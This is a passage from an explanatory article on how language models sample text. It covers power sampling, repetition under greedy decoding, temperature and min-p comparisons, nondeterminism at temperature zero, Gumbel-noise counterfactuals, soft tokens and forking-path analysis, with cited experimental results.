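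Whole-text sharpening acts on individual texts, so it is sensitive to wording. If the ghost story's probability of 0.2 were split evenly between two wordings, their squares would add up to 0.02 instead of 0.04, even though the events were the same. A common outcome that people can describe in many ways may therefore end up less likely than a rarer one with a single stock phrasing.

Mathematical answers may suffer less from this, and *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tried the method on them. Computing the sharpened probabilities exactly would require a sum over every possible text, so the paper used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only the ratio between two texts' probabilities. The program starts with one text, picks a random position, generates a new continuation from there, and decides whether to keep the new version. In the simplest case, with a power of 2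 and plain sampling for the new continuations, it always accepts a more probable text, and accepts a less probable one with a probability equal to the new text's probability divided by the old one's. It would always move from the arrested spy (0.21) to the doctor who goes free (0.45), and would accept the reverse move with probability $0.21/0.45 = 0.47$. If the program repeats this for long enough, the share of time it spends on each path approaches that path's share in the table.

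Karan and Du used a power of 4 and drew new continuations at temperature 0.25, with a matching correction to the acceptance rule. The program built each answer in blocks of 192 tokens, with ten attempted revisions per block. They tested three small models against plain sampling, ordinary low-temperature sampling, and copies of the same models that had gone through reinforcement learning on maths problems. These are the percentages of correct answers on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems:

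| Model | Plain sampling | Low temperature | Whole-text sharpening | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |

Most of the gain over plain sampling that Karan and Du report comes from ordinary low temperature, which accounts for 19.4 of the 25.2 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Whole-text sharpening adds the remaining 5.8 points but generates nearly nine times as many tokens. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, whole-text sharpening beat reinforcement learning for all three models, though the reinforcement learning had used only maths.

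Later results are mixed. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a sampler for the same sharpened distribution that runs 7 to 40 times faster and does at least as well in 13 of 16 combinations of model and test. But *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports little benefit for a newer model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on problems from the AIME, a hard American school competition. On 90 problems from 2022 to 2024, Karan and Du's sampler got 10.0 per cent right, the same as sampling at temperature 0.6 and slightly less than greedy decoding. Across the AIME problems, the share of answers that ended in repetition rose from 6.7 to 13.1 per cent, which suggests that the texts a model finds most probable are not always good ones.

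### Why the most probable text is untypical

If a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the most probable single sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, because heads is more likely at every toss. Its probability is $0.6^{100}$, or about $6.5 \times 10^{-23}$. Any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails is about eleven million times less likely, with a probability of about $5.9 \times 10^{-30}$.

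Suppose a language model simulates 100 coin flips and assigns heads a probability of 0.6 on each flip. Greedy decoding would produce 100 heads every time, because heads is always the more probable result. But only one sequence has 100 heads, while about $1.4 \times 10^{28}$ sequences have exactly 60, with a combined probability of 0.08. The typical sequences, those with between 50 and 70 heads, have a combined probability of about 0.97, although each one is far less probable than 100 heads.

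Finding the most probable text is hard, and greedy decoding can miss it. Suppose a model begins its answer with "yes" with probability 0.4 and "no" with probability 0.6. There is only one way to continue after "yes", but two equally likely ways after "no". Greedy decoding picks "no" and ends with a text of probability 0.3, while the "yes" text has probability 0.4. Beam search reduces this problem by keeping several of the most probable partial texts at each step instead of one.

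In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) showed what happens when a program searches for highly probable text. They used GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model with 762 million weights, to generate 5,000 continuations, each up to 200 tokens long, from the openings of web documents. They counted a continuation as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. They also measured perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average log loss per token. A perplexity of 12 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens.

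| Source of text | Perplexity | Repetitive texts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 12.38 | 0.28 |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66 |
| Beam search, 16 partial texts | 1.48 | 28.94 |
| Plain sampling | 22.73 | 0.22 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 10.25 | 0.66 |
| Top-k, $k = 40$ | 6.88 | 0.78 |
| Top-p, $p = 0.95$ | 13.13 | 0.36 |

Greedy decoding and beam search produced text that was far more probable under the model than human writing, and much of it repeated a single phrase. Holtzman and colleagues suggested that human text is less probable because people avoid stating the obvious. But a gap can arise without any such motive, since a biased coin's typical sequences are also less probable than its most probable one. The coin doesn't explain the repetition, which has a separate cause. Holtzman and colleagues found that each time a phrase is repeated, the model gives a higher probability to repeating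 it again.

Plain sampling had the opposite problem, producing text that was less probable than human text and often incoherent. If GPT-2 had matched the distribution of human writing, its samples would have had about the same perplexity as human text. The researchers blamed the tail, the tens of thousands of unlikely tokens that together receive too much probability. If unsuitable tokens have 1 per cent of the probability at every step, a 200-token text has only a 13 per cent chance of containing none. Once one appears, it becomes part of the context for everything after it.

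Top-p was their remedy, and the text it produced had a perplexity among the closest to that of human text. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, later proved that a probability threshold can guarantee that every token drawn is a possible continuation in the true distribution. Roughly, if a model's probability for a token is never more than 0.001 too high, any token it assigns a probability above 0.001 must be possible. However, the threshold also removes genuine but rare continuations.

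### Loops in reasoning models

Holtzman and colleagues doubted that larger models alone would solve the problem of loops. Larger models and better training data have made loops less severe since GPT-2, but they have returned in reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested open models on AIME problems, generating 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1. They counted a response as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times.

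Pipis and colleagues found that every reasoning model they tested looped at low temperatures, and that smaller models looped more. In one family, the looping rate was 76 per cent for the version with 1.5 billion weights and 37 per cent for the version with 32 billion. OpenThinker3-1.5B, which learned from the outputs of the larger QwQ-32B, looped in 30 per cent of responses under greedy decoding, while QwQ-32B looped in 4 per cent. A perfect copy would have looped as rarely as the original, so they attribute much of the looping to imperfect learning.

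One of their explanations follows from how log loss divides probability among cases a model can't distinguish. Suppose that at some point in a proof, the training texts take the correct next step 70 per cent of the time and restate an earlier fact 30 per cent of the time. A model that can't distinguish the correct step from four others gives each of the five 14 per cent, and gives restating the fact 30 per cent. Greedy decoding then restates the fact, and does so again if the model barely distinguishes the next position from this one. Plain sampling would still try one of the five steps 70 per cent of the time, though usually a wrong one.

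Raising the temperature removed most of the loops, but the smaller models still wrote much longer answers than QwQ-32B. The higher temperature gets a model out of the loop but doesn't help it find the right step.

### Settings for current models

Most default temperatures are between 0.6 and 1. La Rosa found 0.6 in the published settings for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 0.8 in llama.cpp, and 1.0 in OpenAI's and Anthropic's developer documentation, all as of July 2026. Beam search has largely disappeared from chatbots and creative writing, according to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*. The main dispute of the past two years has been about min-p.

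Nguyen and colleagues claimed that min-p improves both the quality and the diversity of text, especially at high temperatures. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Mistral 7B got 18.4 per cent right with min-p at temperature 1.5, compared with 0.7 per cent with top-p. At temperature 0.7, it got 35.2 per cent right with min-p and 36.1 per cent with top-p, so the large advantage appeared only where accuracy was lower with both rules. On GPQA, a set of science questions with four options each, min-p scored 24.6 per cent at temperature 3 while top-p fell below 1 per cent, but random guessing would score 25 per cent.

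Nguyen and colleagues also asked people to rate stories, and reported that min-p consistently scored higher than top-p. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reanalysed the ratings and found that the original paper had left out those for plain sampling, a third of the total. They then compared min-p with plain sampling and top-p separately, for quality and for diversity, at three temperatures. Min-p was significantly better in 5 of the 12 comparisons, and in only 1 after correcting for the number of tests. Nguyen and colleagues added the missing scores and ran a second study with new stories and settings, which they say supports their original conclusion. Schaeffer and colleagues read the new data as further evidence against it.

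Schaeffer and colleagues also compared decoding rules on GSM8K, using many models and 31 temperatures and testing the same number of settings for each rule. Min-p was mostly no better than the others. They accept that it may help at high temperatures, but note that results there are worse overall.

La Rosa's experiments suggest why both sides could find support. He tested thirteen open models at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. On MMLU-Pro, a test with ten-option questions, six of them lost between 17 and 38 percentage points from the lowest temperature to the highest, while the other seven lost at most 10. The six fragile models lost accuracy because they more often reached the length limit or never stated an answer, not because they gave more wrong answers. Every truncation rule he tried improved these models' accuracy at 1.3. He also compared the rules on six robust models, where none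 clearly improved on temperature alone at 0.7 or 1.0. The largest measured gain was 3.3 points, though he could not statistically rule out a gain of up to 9.

Truncation, then, mainly offsets the damage from high temperature, and min-p is one of several rules that can do this. La Rosa used only 50 questions per test and models with at most 12 billion weights, with their extended reasoning switched off. He also measured only accuracy, so his results don't show whether min-p produces more varied stories of the same quality, which was part of the original claim.

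No single temperature is best for every purpose. In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) measured how often four models solved maths, programming and reasoning questions at 16 to 38 temperatures, typically with 1,500 attempts at each. For nearly every question, the success rate had a single peak, at a temperature that varied between questions. The best temperature also depended on the number of attempts. When only one of many attempts needs to be correct, as with programs that can be tested automatically, variety is worth some loss of reliability. The best mixture of temperatures beat any fixed temperature by about 10 per cent for at least some numbers of attempts, but much of that advantage disappeared when Orly and colleagues chose a single temperature to suit the number of attempts.

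## Whether the randomness can be removed

Developers who want a model to give the same answer every time usually fix the random seed or set the temperature to zero. Either step can make a rollout repeatable, but the network still computes the same next-token distribution. For example, after "The visitor turned out to be a", it assigns a probability of 0.5 to "doctor", 0.3 to "spy" and 0.2 to "ghost" with or without these settings.

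### Fixed seeds and greedy decoding

If we again treat everything after the first word as one draw, the story about the visitor uses two random numbers, $r_1$ for the visitor and $r_2$ for the ending. Each pair is a point in a square with sides of length 1. The story ends in an arrest if $r_1$ is below 0.5 (a doctor) and $r_2$ is below 0.1, or if $r_1$ is between 0.5 and 0.8 (a spy) and $r_2$ is below 0.7. These rectangles have areas of 0.05 and 0.21, so they cover 26 per cent of the square.

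A seed picks one point but doesn't move the rectangles. If seed 42 produces 0.60 and 0.35, every run with seed 42 ends with a spy under arrest, but someone who runs the story with a thousand different seeds should still expect about 260 arrests. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, compare this with a Monte Carlo simulation, which scientists describe in terms of probabilities even though a run with a fixed seed is reproducible.

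Hydari and Iqbal add that a seed works only if the weights, the context, the decoding rule and the numerical details of the computation also stay the same. The program must also use the random numbers in the same order, since one extra draw would shift all the later ones. These conditions are harder to meet for AI agents, which act on a model's output by searching the web or editing files, because a web page can change between two runs even if the seed is the same.

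Greedy decoding (temperature 0) doesn't use the random numbers, so it always produces the story in which the doctor goes free. Removing the randomness this way can distort measurements. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring cultural values in language models, cites an example by Miller in which the same model's expected score on a true-or-false test rises from 2/3 at temperature 1 to 3/4 at temperature 0.

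### Why temperature zero still varies

In theory, greedy decoding (temperature zero) gives one text per prompt, but repeated runs of the same prompt often give different texts. *GYROval* notes that Anthropic's documentation warns customers of this.

The variation starts with rounding. Computers store a network's numbers with a limited number of significant digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article by Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an extreme case. The sum $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0, because the first addition rounds the 0.1 away, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1. Horace He also added the same eight numbers in thousands of random orders and got 102 different totals.

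He argues that the common explanation for why a computer adds the same numbers in a different order each time is mostly wrong. According to that explanation, the graphics chips that run language models have many cores working at once, and each core adds its result as soon as it finishes, so the order depends on which one is fastest. He repeated one matrix multiplication a thousand times on such a chip and got exactly the same result every time. Generating text with a typical language model, he says, involves no operation that depends on which core finishes first.

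The batch size, the number of requests that a server processes together, does change. With many requests, each core can do all the additions for one of them. With few requests, this would leave some cores idle, so the software splits a single long sum among several cores and combines the partial sums at the end, which changes the order of addition. The rounding in one customer's answer therefore depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment. The server as a whole is deterministic, since the same set of requests would produce the same outputs, but no customer controls the other requests.

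He tested the effect with Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large open model from Alibaba. He gave it the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and generated 1,000 tokens each time. This produced 80 different texts, all identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed after Feynman's date of birth, where 992 of the 1,000 completions continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The most common complete text appeared only 78 times, so most of the branching happened later.

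When the two leading tokens have almost the same score, rounding can decide which one greedy decoding picks. Two runs can then continue from contexts that differ by one word, and the text that follows can differ much more. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites work by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy on the same test varied by more than ten per cent between runs at temperature zero.

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured how much token probabilities vary across repeated runs. They ran four open models with 8 to 12 billion weights on four kinds of chip, with batches of 2 to 16 requests, and repeated each configuration 50 times. The probability varied by less than 0.01 percentage points for about 90 per cent of the tokens they tracked, and by as much as 5 points for roughly 1 per cent.

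The large changes occurred where several tokens were plausible, and softmax explains why. A small change $\delta$ in a token's score changes its probability $p$ by about

$$p(1-p)\,\delta$$

which is $0.25\,\delta$ at a probability of 0.5 but only $0.01\,\delta$ at 0.99. Fu and colleagues found that the scores themselves varied by similar amounts everywhere. The four models also varied about equally, so they suggest that a model whose answers change more between runs probably writes longer answers or has more positions where several tokens compete.

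These shifts also make fixed seeds less reliable for reproducing an output. If rounding moves the boundary between "doctor" and "spy" from 0.500 to 0.503, any $r_1$ between those two values gives a different visitor.

He's fix was to rewrite the three operations that involve long sums so that they add in the same order at every batch size. With the new code, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical. The fix takes extra time. In a separate test, a smaller model needed 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short texts with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version, and 42 seconds after He improved one component. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the same method became part of SGLang, a program for running models on servers. According to *GYROval*, by September 2026 deterministic settings reduced the amount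 of text a server could produce by about a third, and commercial services still did not guarantee identical outputs. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes a project called LLM-42 that tries to save time by generating text at full speed, checking it, and going back to correct it only for requests that need determinism.

Rounding matters in reinforcement learning too. One program usually generates the rollouts while another computes their probabilities to update the weights, and the two round differently. In an experiment by He, training collapsed partway through unless he corrected for the mismatch or made the two programs agree exactly.

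A model can produce identical outputs even when it is uncertain. If two tokens are almost equally likely, deterministic software picks the same one every time, but a different chip or software version could pick the other.

### A draw as scores plus noise

The program can also generate all of a rollout's randomness as a list of numbers before the first token. One way to do this, the Gumbel-max trick, lets researchers ask how a particular rollout would have gone under another prompt.

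For every token $v$ in the vocabulary, the program takes a random number $u_v$ between 0 and 1 and turns it into a noise value

$$g_v = -\ln(-\ln u_v)$$

Statisticians call the distribution of these values the Gumbel distribution, and most of them fall between −1 and 4. The program adds each token's noise to its score and picks the token with the highest total:

$$\text{next token} = \arg\max_v \,(z_v + g_v)$$

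This is greedy decoding applied to noisy scores, and it chooses each token with exactly its softmax probability. To see why, let $Z = \sum_w e^{z_w}$. A noise value is below $x$ with probability $\exp(-e^{-x})$. Token $v$ wins with a total of $x$ if its own total is $x$ and every other total is lower. Multiplying these probabilities and adding up over all values of $x$ gives

$$P(v \text{ wins}) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{z_v - x} \exp\!\left(-e^{-x} Z\right) dx = \int_0^\infty e^{z_v} e^{-sZ}\, ds = \frac{e^{z_v}}{Z}$$

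where the second step substitutes $s = e^{-x}$.

The table applies the trick to the visitor example. It uses the logarithms of the probabilities as scores, which doesn't change the result because they differ from the original scores by the same amount for every token. In the second version, the prompt sets the story in a hospital, but the noise is the same.

| Word | Noise | Original probability | Total | Hospital probability | Total |
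|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | 0.10 | 0.5 | −0.59 | 0.7 | −0.26 |
| spy | 1.10 | 0.3 | −0.10 | 0.2 | −0.51 |
| ghost | 0.40 | 0.2 | −1.21 | 0.1 | −1.90 |

The visitor in the original rollout is a spy because that word happened to receive a lot of noise. With the same noise, the visitor in the hospital version is a doctor. If the noise for "spy" had been 2 instead of 1.10, the visitor would have been a spy in both versions. So fixing the noise determines what this rollout would have been in a hospital.

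### The same noise under another prompt

Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, built a sampler of this kind. Their program stores the state of the random number generator at every step and recreates the noise from it. Reusing the seed alone would not be enough, because when a user changes a word in the middle of an answer and regenerates the rest, the program starts at a later token and the random numbers would no longer line up with their old positions.

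Chatzi and colleagues asked Meta's Llama 3 8B-Instruct for a fantasy story about a captain. In the original, Captain Lyra finds an island that grants a wish, reaches for its gold and ends up alone. They then changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and regenerated the rest. With new noise, the story soon turned to a sea goddess and eternal youth. With the original noise, the next sentence and part of the one after it matched the original word for word, but then Maeve wished for her lost love to return and the story ended happily. Because this version and the original used the same noise, the difference between them came from the name and the changes that followed from it.

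They also tried the method on answers to 2,000 questions, replacing one randomly chosen token in each answer. With two models and a range of temperatures and truncation settings, text regenerated with the same noise was closer to the original than text regenerated with new noise.

Holding the noise fixed can reveal effects that don't appear in averages. Chatzi and colleagues had the Llama model invent census records and kept 114 of them, in which men and women had the same median income. They then switched each person's sex and regenerated the later entries with the same noise. Income stayed the same or fell in most records switched from male to female, and stayed the same or rose in most switched from female to male.

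The method can also compare different models. If two models answer the same questions with the same noise, luck accounts for less of the difference between their scores. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) reports that coupled generation needed up to 75 per cent fewer samples to reach the same conclusions on several tests. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses the idea to rewrite student work, replaying the noise under a prompt that specifies a different score.

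Often nobody has stored the noise, but *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) shows how to infer plausible noise from the finished text. At each position, the token in the text must have had the highest total of score plus noise. The program draws a plausible value for that total, draws lower totals for all the other tokens, and subtracts the scores to get the noise. Many settings of the noise fit the same text, so the method gives a range of possible alternatives.

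Ravfogel and colleagues used this to test methods meant to edit a single fact in a model. One method had changed the weights of GPT-2 XL so that the model would place the Louvre in Rome. They took 500 sentences that the original model had generated from the first five words of randomly chosen Wikipedia sentences and replayed their noise on the edited model. The new versions differed from the originals by 10 to 15 per cent on their measure of edit distance, whereas nearly all would have stayed the same if the edit had changed only the Louvre. Other methods caused larger changes. For 75 sentences that placed the Louvre in Paris, 54.6 per cent of the new versions placed it in Rome and the rest still placed it in Paris. Some also changed unrelated details, such as the founder and the date.

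All these results depend on how the program turns random numbers into tokens. The method from the first section, which lays the probabilities end to end on a line, gives the same frequencies as the Gumbel-max trick but can give different counterfactuals. Suppose $r_1$ is 0.78, which falls in the stretch for "spy", from 0.5 to 0.8. A new prompt changes the probabilities to 0.30 for the doctor, 0.45 for the spy and 0.25 for the ghost. The stretch for "spy" now runs from 0.30 to 0.75, so the same random number gives a ghost, even though the spy has become more likely.

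The Gumbel-max trick rules this out. A different token can replace the original only if its probability has grown by a larger factor, or shrunk by a smaller one, than the original's. Here the probability of "spy" grew by a factor of 1.5 and that of "ghost" by 1.25, so "spy" stays. Chatzi and colleagues call this property counterfactual stability. They consider it desirable but accept that whether it is appropriate depends on the application.

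Ravfogel and colleagues point out that no amount of output could show which of the two mechanisms a program uses, since both produce the same frequencies. They chose Gumbel noise partly because it has a long history in the study of human choice. If a program sampled with Gumbel noise and someone saved the noise, there is a factual answer to what a rollout would have been under different conditions. If the sampler is unknown, the answer depends partly on an assumption about how it works.

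A more practical weakness is that the method preserves words rather than meanings. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that the method always raises the probability of the token that originally appeared. If an agent picked option A from a list and the new prompt reorders the options, the method still makes the letter A more likely, though it now stands for a different action.

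### Passing on the whole distribution

The methods so far all choose one token at each step. Could a program give the network the whole distribution instead?

Some researchers avoid the random draw by replacing a token's embedding (the list of numbers that represents it in the network) with a weighted average of several tokens' embeddings, called a soft token. For the visitor, this would be 0.5 times the embedding of "doctor" plus 0.3 times that of "spy" plus 0.2 times that of "ghost". In principle, the soft token carries information about all three possibilities to the next step. In practice, programs first drop the least likely tokens and rescale the probabilities of the rest. They use soft tokens only for a model's intermediate reasoning, and write the final answer in ordinary tokens so that people can read it.

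In *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested soft tokens on three reasoning models with 32 billion weights each. They used eight tests, four in mathematics, three in programming and one in science. The table gives the average scores they report. The last column shows soft tokens with added Gumbel noise.

| Model | Greedy | Sampled | Soft | Soft with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
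| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 71.57 | 78.50 | 72.13 | 79.55 |
| QwQ-32B | 82.64 | 82.35 | 80.06 | 83.04 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 76.85 | 82.99 | 79.21 | 83.41 |

Soft tokens scored lower than ordinary sampling for all three models. With the DeepSeek model, they scored about the same as greedy decoding, more than six points below sampling. Randomness usually helps, but with QwQ-32B, greedy decoding scored slightly higher than sampling, and soft tokens scored lowest of the three methods.

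Three of the averages don't match the individual scores in the paper. Recalculated from those scores, the average for soft tokens on the DeepSeek model is 71.50 instead of 72.13, and the averages for the noisy versions are 83.63 on QwQ and 84.62 on Skywork. With these corrections, soft tokens score just below greedy decoding on the DeepSeek model, and the gains from noise are somewhat larger on the other two.

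To find out why soft tokens did badly, Wu and colleagues recorded nearly a million steps of QwQ-32B's reasoning on competition problems. At each step, they compared the next-token distribution after the soft token with the distributions after its most probable component alone and its second most probable component alone. At most steps, the soft token led to almost the same distribution as its most probable component, even though the second most probable component often led to a completely different one.

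They then examined the network's layers with the logit lens, a method that converts the numbers at each layer into a list of likely next tokens. The input mixed two tokens that led to different continuations, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. In the first two or three layers, words from both continuations appeared. In later layers, words from the more heavily weighted token's continuation took over and most of the others disappeared. Because this happens at every step, reasoning with soft tokens avoids the random draw but stays close to the greedy path, losing most of the alternatives that soft tokens were meant to keep.

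Wu and colleagues added Gumbel noise to the logarithms of the probabilities, then converted the totals back into a distribution with softmax instead of picking the highest. The result is still a mixture, but the leading token varies from run to run. This raised the averages by 3 to 7 points, reportedly putting them 0.4 to 1.1 points above ordinary sampling. Most of the benefit therefore comes from restoring the randomness, and the mixture adds at most a small further gain. Part of the margin over sampling may come from Wu and colleagues having tried seven noise settings before choosing one.

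Other researchers argue that a network can follow several paths at once without choosing between them. Hao and colleagues suggested this in 2024 for COCONUT, a method that feeds a model's hidden state back in as its next input. Gozeten and colleagues, among others, have since developed theoretical accounts of how this could work. Wu and colleagues reply that there was no empirical evidence for it.

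The disagreement arises partly because the models differ. COCONUT trains a model further to use continuous inputs, while Wu and colleagues gave soft tokens to models that had only ever received single tokens. Their experiments are good evidence that these models don't search in parallel when given a mixture, but they don't show that a model trained to do so couldn't. Wu and colleagues doubt that further training would be enough, because they think the behavior comes from the transformer design and next-token training, but they did not test this.

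To calculate the 0.26 probability of an arrest exactly, without random draws, a model would have to consider the doctor, the spy and the ghost separately, weight each result by that visitor's probability, and add up the weighted results. To write a story, it would still have to choose one visitor, either by a fixed rule, which would give the same story each time, or by a random draw.

### Noise at the start

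Randomness can also enter through the prompt. In Simmons's paper on coin tosses, an imaginary user is equally likely to type "flip a coin", "toss a coin" or "simulate a coin". If greedy decoding returns "Heads" for the first two and "Tails" for the third, the user would get heads two times out of three, even though the decoding is deterministic.

*Roll the dice* (Nagarajan et al., 2025) proposes putting the randomness in the input. A model trained this way receives a meaningless random string before the prompt, and different strings lead to different answers even under greedy decoding. For the model to keep the original outcome distribution in the visitor story, 26 per cent of the strings would have to lead to an arrest.

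Gumbel noise can also be drawn before the first token, but the network never receives it, and it only affects which token is selected at each step. A random string is part of the context, so in principle the network can use it to choose the visitor and the ending together before generating the first word.

Training with log loss does little to teach a model this, however. If every training text came with a fresh random string, the string would contain no information about the text, and the best prediction would not depend on it. Using the strings can lower a model's loss only if the same string appears with the same text more than once, for instance when the model trains on the data several times. Experiments are needed to determine how well the learned connection carries over to new strings and whether the resulting texts occur with the right frequencies.

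Text diffusion models work on a whole block of text at once. One kind also starts from noise, a block of random numbers that it refines in many steps until it becomes text. If the steps are deterministic, the initial noise fixes the entire text, including its ending. The probability of each outcome is then the share of starting blocks that lead to it, much as 26 per cent of the points in the square lead to an arrest. Another kind starts with a block of blanks and fills in some of them at each step, usually by random draws, so its randomness enters along the way, as in left-to-right generation.

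## How single draws add up to different outcomes

The possible continuations of a context form a tree. Each possible next token is a branch, each branch splits again at the next position, and a rollout is one path from the root to a leaf. Most of the probability falls on a tiny fraction of the leaves, but that fraction still contains far too many leaves to list.

### The size of the tree

In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) use entropy to measure the effective size of the tree. If $H$ is the entropy of the whole text in bits,

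$$\text{effective number of texts} = 2^{H}$$

Entropy can be converted into the number of equally likely texts that would give the same entropy. For the first word of the visitor story, the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 have an entropy of 1.49 bits, so the choice is as uncertain as one among 2.8 equally likely words.

The average entropies of successive tokens add up to the entropy of the text. At 0.5 bits per token, the branching factor, or effective number of options at each step, is only $2^{0.5} \approx 1.41$. But a text of 200 tokens then has 100 bits of entropy, which makes about $2^{100} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{30}$ typical texts.

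Yang and colleagues measured branching factors between 1.23 and 1.35, or 0.3 to 0.4 bits per token, when several Llama models answered science exam questions. Stories branch more than this. One base model had a branching factor of 4.05 on a story-writing task, and post-training lowered it to 2.17. Over 200 tokens, that reduces the number of texts from about $2^{404}$ to $2^{224}$.

These counts are rough because the entropy varies from one rollout to another, since one early word may lead to a stock phrase and another to an open-ended description. Even so, in a long sampled text, the average log loss per token is close to the average entropy of the distributions along that same text. Yang and colleagues rely on this weaker result.

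The branching factor also usually fell as the models wrote more, even after prompts of random characters. When the researchers replaced the start of a text with random tokens, the branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model continued. They conclude that much of the decline comes from the model's own growing output.

### Which draws matter

Most of the $2^{100}$ texts differ in wording, or in the route they take to the same result. To study results, a researcher chooses a rule that assigns each complete text to a category, such as its final answer. As a formula, the probability of a result $k$ in the outcome distribution is

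$$o(k \mid \text{context}) = \sum_{\text{texts with result } k} P(\text{text} \mid \text{context})$$

The same rollouts have a different outcome distribution under each rule for classifying them. In the visitor story, a word that changes the visitor's hair colour may matter in a study of appearance but not in a study of arrests.

The result may account for only a small part of the variation between sampled texts, which can be measured as entropy. The entropy of a text equals the entropy of its result plus the entropy that remains once the result is known. The answer to a question with four options has at most 2 bits of entropy, so if the whole text has 100 bits, at least 98 come from variation in how the model reaches and words its answer.

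Single draws change the outcome distribution under a strict constraint. Before a draw, the probability of a result is the average of its probabilities after each possible next token $v$:

$$o(k \mid \text{context}) = \sum_v P(v \mid \text{context})\; o(k \mid \text{context}, v)$$

In the visitor example, the probability of an arrest is 0.26, the weighted average of 0.1, 0.7 and 0. A draw can raise or lower that probability, but under plain sampling the expected change is zero.

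This limits how many large changes a rollout can contain. Let $p_0$ be the probability of some result at the start and $p_t$ its probability after $t$ draws. At the end, $p_t$ is 1 or 0, because the result has either occurred or not. Each change averages zero given everything before it, so the changes are uncorrelated and their variances add up:

$$E\Big[\sum_t (p_t - p_{t-1})^2\Big] = p_0(1-p_0)$$

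In the story, the total variance is $0.26 \times 0.74 = 0.192$, of which the choice of visitor contributes 0.084 and the choice of ending 0.108. The total can never exceed 0.25, so a sampled rollout of any length contains on average at most about six changes of 20 percentage points or more in the outcome's probability, though it can contain thousands of small ones.

The averaging rule also casts doubt on one finding by Yang and colleagues. They cut off a reasoning model's answers at the 25th or 200th token, sampled new endings, and found that accuracy fell sharply. They attribute the fall to the model's commitment to its path. But if the same decoding rule produced both the openings and the new endings, the complete texts have the same distribution as before and therefore the same expected accuracy. The fall must come from another difference, perhaps in the settings or in which openings they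 used.

### Forking Paths Analysis

To find the draws that matter in real text, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, developed a method they call Forking Paths Analysis. It works as follows:

1. The program generates a base rollout by greedy decoding and records the most probable tokens at each position.
2. At every position, it takes each token with a probability of at least 5 per cent, up to ten of them. It appends that token to the base text before that position and samples 30 continuations.
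3. Another language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, extracts the final answer from each text.
4. The program calculates how often each answer follows each token, then averages these results using the tokens' probabilities as weights. This gives the outcome distribution at that position.
5. A statistical test looks for sudden changes from one position to the next.

In the visitor story, the base rollout contains "doctor". At that position the program would sample 90 continuations, 30 for each visitor. If 3 of the doctor stories, 21 of the spy stories and none of the ghost stories ended in an arrest, the estimate would again be 0.26. At the next position, "doctor" is part of the context, so the estimate would drop to about 0.1. A position where the outcome distribution changes sharply is called a forking point.

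The paper's formula for the fourth step also multiplies each continuation's result by its probability. This is correct for a sum over all possible continuations, but sampled continuations already appear in proportion to their probabilities. Weighting them again would favour the most probable texts, much as whole-text sharpening does, so the usual estimate counts all 30 sampled continuations equally.

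For the statistical test, the program reduces each outcome distribution to one number, its distance from the starting distribution. It then fits straight lines to the curve of these distances and estimates the probability that the curve contains at least one abrupt break. A slow drift appears as a sloping line without a break. The test can miss a switch between two answers if both distributions are equally far from the starting one.

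Bigelow and colleagues applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-3.5, using about 30 questions for most tasks. Each base rollout required about a million tokens and cost about two dollars.

| Task | What the model has to do | Rollouts with a change point (%) | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinFlip | Track which side of a coin is up | 0 | 0.20 |
| LastLetter | Join the last letters of four names | 63 | 0.30 |
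| AQuA | Solve multiple-choice maths problems | 30 | 0.33 |
| GSM8K | Solve school maths problems | 27 | 0.18 |
| MMLU | Answer exam questions in many subjects | 43 | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA | Combine several facts | 32 | 0.26 |
| StoryCloze | Write a story with one of two given endings | 7 | 0.27 |

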